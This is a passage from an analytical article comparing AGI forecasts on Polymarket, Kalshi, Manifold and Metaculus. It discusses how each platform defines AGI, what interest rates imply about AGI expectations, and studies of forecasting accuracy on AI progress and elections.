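The distortion can also go the other way. If the trader expected a dollar to be worth twice as much after AGI, perhaps because wages had collapsed and people had only savings to live on, the same reasoning would give a price of 67 cents when the trader believed the probability was 50%. Readers can't correct the price for this distortion unless they know which future the traders expect.

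Scores have the same flaw, because Metaculus won't award them after a catastrophe either. If a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of human extinction by some date and humanity survives, an honest forecast of 20% will earn a Baseline score of 68, while a forecast of 0.1% will earn almost 100. If humanity doesn't survive, neither forecast will earn anything. A forecaster who cared only about points would therefore enter the lowest number allowed. Metaculus relies on its forecasters' honesty here, which is more reasonable when honesty lowers their score than when it loses them money.

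### What each platform counts as AGI

The currently open AGI questions differ in the event they cover, the form of the answer, and how much attention they get.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 14% | May 11, 2026 | OpenAI or its representative announces that it has created AGI |
| Manifold: AGI When? | About 2030 | Undated | An AI passes a high-quality, adversarial Turing test |
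| Metaculus: first weakly general AI | Median September 3, 2027 | July 26, 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a form of Turing test |
| Metaculus: first general AI | Median November 8, 2030 | July 26, 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car |

The Polymarket price comes from Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which recorded $10 of trading in the preceding 24 hours. By June, the contract had drawn a total of $78,000 and 504 traders, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million. Even on a contract this short, a slightly wrong price can persist because traders may earn more from interest than from correcting it. In May, a trader who put the chance at 12% could have bought No for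 86 cents and expected to gain 2.3% by the end of December, before fees. Interest at 5% would have paid 3.2% over the same period.

This contract depends on an announcement by OpenAI, so it pays even if the claim is premature, and it doesn't pay if Anthropic or Google builds AGI first. Kalshi's AGI contracts also depend on an OpenAI announcement. A company may have commercial or legal reasons to use or avoid the word "AGI", so these prices partly measure opinion about OpenAI's public relations.

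Manifold's *AGI When?* depends on a Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from a person by talking to both. It refers readers to a Metaculus question for suggested test conditions. A Manifold trader remarked that the two sites' forecasts, once far apart, were now both 2030, though with different definitions. The matching dates show less agreement than they seem to, because Metaculus's question has more requirements. According to Longterm Wiki, it requires physical skill and broad expertise as well as an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges actively try to expose the AI. If the two Turing tests are equally hard, Manifold's event can't come later than Metaculus's and will probably come sooner. Forecasters who gave the same year for both would have to think that the extra requirements add almost no delay.

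Long-running questions can also remain open after their creators leave the platform. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several related markets deleted their account, and traders then had to discuss how the markets should resolve.

Metaculus's definition also has faults. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says it is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities. The review also finds it too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or produce new scientific ideas. On the podcast, Labenz pointed out that judges can identify an AI because it knows too much, and that its makers have no commercial reason to change this. Turan agreed that the wording was not ideal, noted that both Metaculus questions date from 2020, and suggested replacing a single AGI question with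 about 30 narrower ones.

The median forecast for when general AI will arrive has also moved a lot. According to 80,000 Hours, it was 50 years away in 2020, and in February 2026 forecasters gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2033. By late July the median on Metaculus was November 2030, more than two years earlier. A Polymarket price from May would therefore be hard to compare with a Metaculus median from July, even if the definitions matched.

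Some of Metaculus's AGI forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. In July the median dates for weakly general and general AI were 38 months apart. Yet on a separate question, the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was only 28.1 months, even though superintelligence ought to come after general AI. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because the gap between two medians can differ from the median gap. Only 357 people had answered the separate question, compared with at least 1,800 for each of the others. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found a similar mismatch earlier, of 57 months against about 26, and suggested the small pool of forecasters as one possible reason.

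The choice of forecasters may affect the forecast date as much as the definition of AGI does. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, though the forecast predates ChatGPT. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median of 2050 from an April and May 2026 survey of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters. LEAP used a stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Because both the forecasters and the definition differ from Metaculus's, the 20-year gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

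### Reading AGI expectations from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have proposed looking at a much larger market, the one that sets long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). They argue that investors who expected AGI soon would push these rates up. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay more.

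In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of their consumption plus the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If people expected AGI to raise growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. It would also be 11% if growth stayed at 2% and the yearly extinction risk were 8%. In 2023 the three researchers concluded from low long-term rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

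This method avoids several problems with AGI contracts. Bonds pay interest while their holders wait, nobody has to rule on whether AGI has arrived, and the prospect of doom raises interest rates instead of making the bet worthless. But the method works only if the investors who set bond prices have thought about AGI and acted on their conclusions. People who expect AGI soon may have too little capital to move a market worth trillions of dollars, and a bet on rising rates could lose money for years before other investors agreed. Interest rates also respond to government debt, central banks and borrowing to build data centers, so a rise alone would not show when investors expect AGI. Workers who fear that AI will take their wages might save more, which would push rates down.

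## How accurate the platforms have been, on AI and in general

The platforms' designs give reason to expect betting to do better on some questions and scoring on others, so much depends on how accurate each has been in practice. Their average Brier scores are hard to compare because they depend heavily on which questions each platform asks.

### Why average scores can't rank the platforms

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly on hard questions. The expected Brier score is about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance but 0.25 for a coin flip. Metaculus made this point in 2023 after critics said its score of 0.207 on AI questions was close to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability was between 30% and 70%.

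The mix of topics can reverse a ranking of platforms. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, scored 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets that had close counterparts on other platforms. Polymarket averaged 0.165 and Kalshi 0.199, where lower is better. The paper then recalculated both averages as if 70% of the questions had been about elections and geopolitics, 21% about the economy and only 3% about sport, where both exchanges did worst. With the same forecasts, Kalshi's average fell to 0.151 and Polymarket's to 0.155, which put Kalshi ahead.

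Hypermind, a play-money exchange that gives its best traders cash prizes, averaged a score of 0.119 on its own markets. In its report on its own accuracy, Hypermind concludes only that the three platforms are probably about equally accurate. Its score also counts each answer in a multiple-choice market separately, which can make a forecaster look more accurate than they are. In a race with ten candidates, someone who knows nothing and gives each candidate 10% will average 0.09.

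Calibration figures have a similar weakness. All three platforms had an average calibration error of 2 percentage points or less, but 88% of the Kalshi markets in that calculation had a price between 45 and 50 cents at their midpoint. Prices that close to 50 cents give little information about the outcome, even when they are well calibrated.

Accuracy comparisons can mislead when platforms are scored on different questions, as they were in one study of the 2024 US elections. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) summarizes the study, by Clinton and Huang, in which 93% of markets on PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Kalshi's head of media relations told DL News that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". Each percentage covers a different set of markets. In *Diversity,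 Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored several venues on the same presidential race over the same days, and PredictIt did worse. It scored 0.219, where lower is better, while four betting venues without a cap, including Kalshi, scored between 0.166 and 0.185.

That comparison has its own weakness, because a presidential race has only one winner. A constant 59% forecast for Donald Trump would have scored 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast. If Trump had lost, the 59% forecast would have scored 0.35. Kalshi also supplied the trading data for the study.

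### Markets, polls and superforecasters

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the tournament that produced Good Judgment. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market, give probabilities on their own, or give them as part of a team. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams had up to 15 members and the researchers left out superforecasters, so the results don't depend on an elite group.

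In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. Team forecasts beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then recalibrated the result. The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a forecast about AI is also most useful.

Metaculus's method falls between the plain average and the full adjustment. Its Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, but it doesn't weight forecasters by skill or recalibrate, and most Metaculus forecasters don't work in teams. The experiment therefore can't show whether a Metaculus median would beat a market. It is also weak evidence about cash stakes, since traders competed on ranked earnings much as the other forecasters competed on ranked Brier scores.

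Good Judgment compared its own superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money market, on 25 interest-rate meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks (Karvetski, *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*). Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159. The superforecasters did better on 76% of days. When Karvetski gave each meeting equal weight, however long its question had been open, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126.

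This test is fairer than most because it used matched questions and included every meeting that both platforms covered. But one day's forecast for a meeting is usually close to the previous day's, so the effective sample is much nearer to 25 than 1,756. Karvetski works for Good Judgment and gives no margin of error. The superforecasters are a hand-picked professional panel, so their success doesn't show that an open crowd on Metaculus would beat Polymarket. The result also may not apply to AI, because AI laboratories choose their own launch dates and keep much of their research secret, while central banks decide on fixed dates and respond largely to published data.

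### Real money against play money

In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) found that TradeSports, where people bet cash, was about as accurate as NewsFutures, where they bet play money and a few top players could win prizes. If profit makes markets accurate, TradeSports should have done better. The researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on game day for 208 American football games in 2003. The average probability given to the losing team was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The average prediction in a contest that scored people on stated probabilities was slightly worse, at 0.443.

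The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to do research, but rich traders may have made their money in ways unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money site, traders can get rich only by predicting well, so skilled forecasters gain influence. Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures, though the prices came from an automatic program and the traders didn't know about the study.

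Football may also suit play-money markets unusually well. Journalists cover every team closely, so a cash incentive can prompt little extra research. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites another study in which real money improved accuracy on events outside sport.

In 2025 a student on Manifold planned a more current test, which would compare Polymarket and Manifold on at least 150 pairs of markets with identical rules, using prices from one week before each pair resolved. While the test was pending, traders gave a 55% chance that it would show Polymarket to be significantly more accurate. In the early data, the student had mistakenly paired a market on the Federal Reserve's November 2024 meeting with one on its November 2023 meeting. Some Manifold prices had also stayed wrong for weeks because traders had forgotten about those markets.

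Metaculus was more accurate than Manifold on 64 questions that a bot had copied from one site to the other. Its average Brier score was 0.084, and Manifold's was 0.107. A Metaculus employee ran the analysis, and Metaculus had many more forecasters on the questions, many of which were about the war in Ukraine.

Most of the smaller comparisons concern US elections. Some come from Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* and others from contests that users ran on Manifold. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) instead tested whether people's stated beliefs add information that market prices lack.

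| Comparison | Questions | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-money forecasters and real-money markets (Astral Codex Ten) | 2022 US elections | Every non-money forecaster did better | Races tend to swing together |
| Manifold and PredictIt (Manifold) | Ten questions on the 2022 midterms | Manifold did better | Same election, few questions |
| Metaculus and real-money markets (Astral Codex Ten) | 2024 presidential winner | Metaculus gave Trump about 50%, the markets about 60%; Trump won | One outcome |
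| Manifold and Polymarket (Manifold) | 2024 US elections | The organizer leaned toward Polymarket | Provisional judgement |
| Prices with and without stated beliefs (Dana and colleagues) | Events with both kinds of forecast | Combining them beat prices alone | Doesn't compare rival platforms |

The 2022 and 2024 elections support opposite conclusions about which kind of platform is more accurate. When one party does better than expected across the country, any platform that leaned toward that party will look accurate in many races, even if it was lucky only once.

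### Whether more trading improves accuracy

Kalshi and Polymarket attract far more money than earlier prediction markets, and their operators present this as a reason to trust them. Asterisk tested the claim on 5,703 resolved markets from the two exchanges, leaving out sport, entertainment and other subjects that the author considered useless for decisions. Higher trading volume went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets, there was no statistically significant link, either 30 or 7 days before the outcome. Too few questions overlapped to compare the exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold.

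Much of the money on AI is in monthly contracts, where higher trading volume has no proven benefit for accuracy. Longer contracts with more volume do tend to be more accurate. The extra money might be the reason, but popular subjects may also be easier to forecast.

Crane and Strumpf's election data include an example of a market with little money forecasting less accurately than a poll-based model. Kalshi beat the poll-based models in the presidential race and across 19 Senate races, but in 24 House races it scored 0.241 against 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model (lower is better). The House contracts opened only six days before the election and drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Polymarket's contract on the best AI model at the end of December 2026 had drawn a similar amount when Struct took its snapshot.

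The number of traders may matter more for accuracy than the amount they bet, because one wealthy trader can greatly increase a market's volume without adding another person's opinion. *Political Leanings in Web3 Betting* (2024) found that Polymarket's political markets were more accurate when more people took part, while higher volume may have added noise.

### Metaculus's early record on AI

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction.

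About 70% of the final forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. But their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers, even though the tournament offered prizes. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful forecasting. Forecasts were no less accurate over longer horizons, and no more accurate on questions with more forecasters.

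In 2023, Metaculus analyzed its own forecasts on 152 AI questions, using scores where lower is better. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207, and the weighted version that Metaculus later retired scored 0.182. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. On the 88 questions with numerical answers, the Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the weighted version 0.103, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly across the possible answers. Luck could explain a good deal of the yes-or-no result, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time in Metaculus's simulation.

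These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of Prieto's questions came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tournament's questions also ran on Hypermind at the same time, which could have allowed a direct comparison with a market, but Prieto analyzed only the Metaculus forecasts.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* measures the accuracy of 4,215 AI markets. Three days after a market opened, its price had a Brier score about 17% better than a constant forecast equal to the overall share of AI markets that resolved Yes. The improvement was 31% halfway through a market's life and 64% three days before it resolved. These figures are only a loose guide because the author selected markets using facts nobody could have known at the time, such as how many traders they eventually attracted. The author decided to hide the post after a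 reader pointed this out.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

The more recent evidence comes from surveys and panels. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

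Some of these forecasts came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a level it reached in April. Superforecasters predicted combined annualized revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

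Evaluating forecasts before their deadline tends to make forecasters look too cautious. If someone predicts that AI will score 50% on a benchmark by the end of 2026, a score of 60% in October already proves the forecast too low, but a score of 40% doesn't yet prove it too high. The gap between forecasts and results on FrontierMath was far too large for this effect to explain.

Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed a survey about progress in 2025 and found much smaller errors on several benchmarks. The survey's 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

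| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

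The organizers updated some starting values after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, so later respondents had an easier task. Even these unusually bullish respondents expected only about half the revenue the companies achieved. They gave 60%, 30% and 65% chances that three of the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models would rise. All three rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

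The two groups' forecasts can be roughly compared on FrontierMath. The survey's median respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, most LEAP forecasters expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Neither group was betting, so cash stakes can't explain the difference, which probably reflects who the forecasters were and whether they expected the recent pace of progress to continue. Todd and Epoch AI both scored stated forecasts rather than market prices, so their results can't show whether traders on Kalshi or Polymarket would have done better.

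### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of them in 2000. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027.

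In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. This was not necessarily a better forecast than Todd's 7%, because it allowed two more years. If traders had thought the chance was the same in every month, 31% by the end of 2029 would imply about 9% by September 2026. If they expected AI to keep improving, the implied chance for those first 14 months would be lower.

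Manifold's rules also required a journal to publish the proof after peer review or the Clay institute to accept it, and people could not contribute any new mathematical insights. A trader who thought there was a 39% chance of AI solving a problem in time, and an 80% chance that the solution would meet these conditions, would have priced the contract at 31%. Todd wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI's solution had not yet been formally validated and that validation could take several years, so the solution might not produce a Yes before the deadline.

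A fair comparison would need forecasts made in July 2025 on both Metaculus and a real-money exchange, with the same deadline and the same rules on acceptance and human help. The same person could give a 7% forecast for 2027 and accept a 31% price for 2029 without contradiction.
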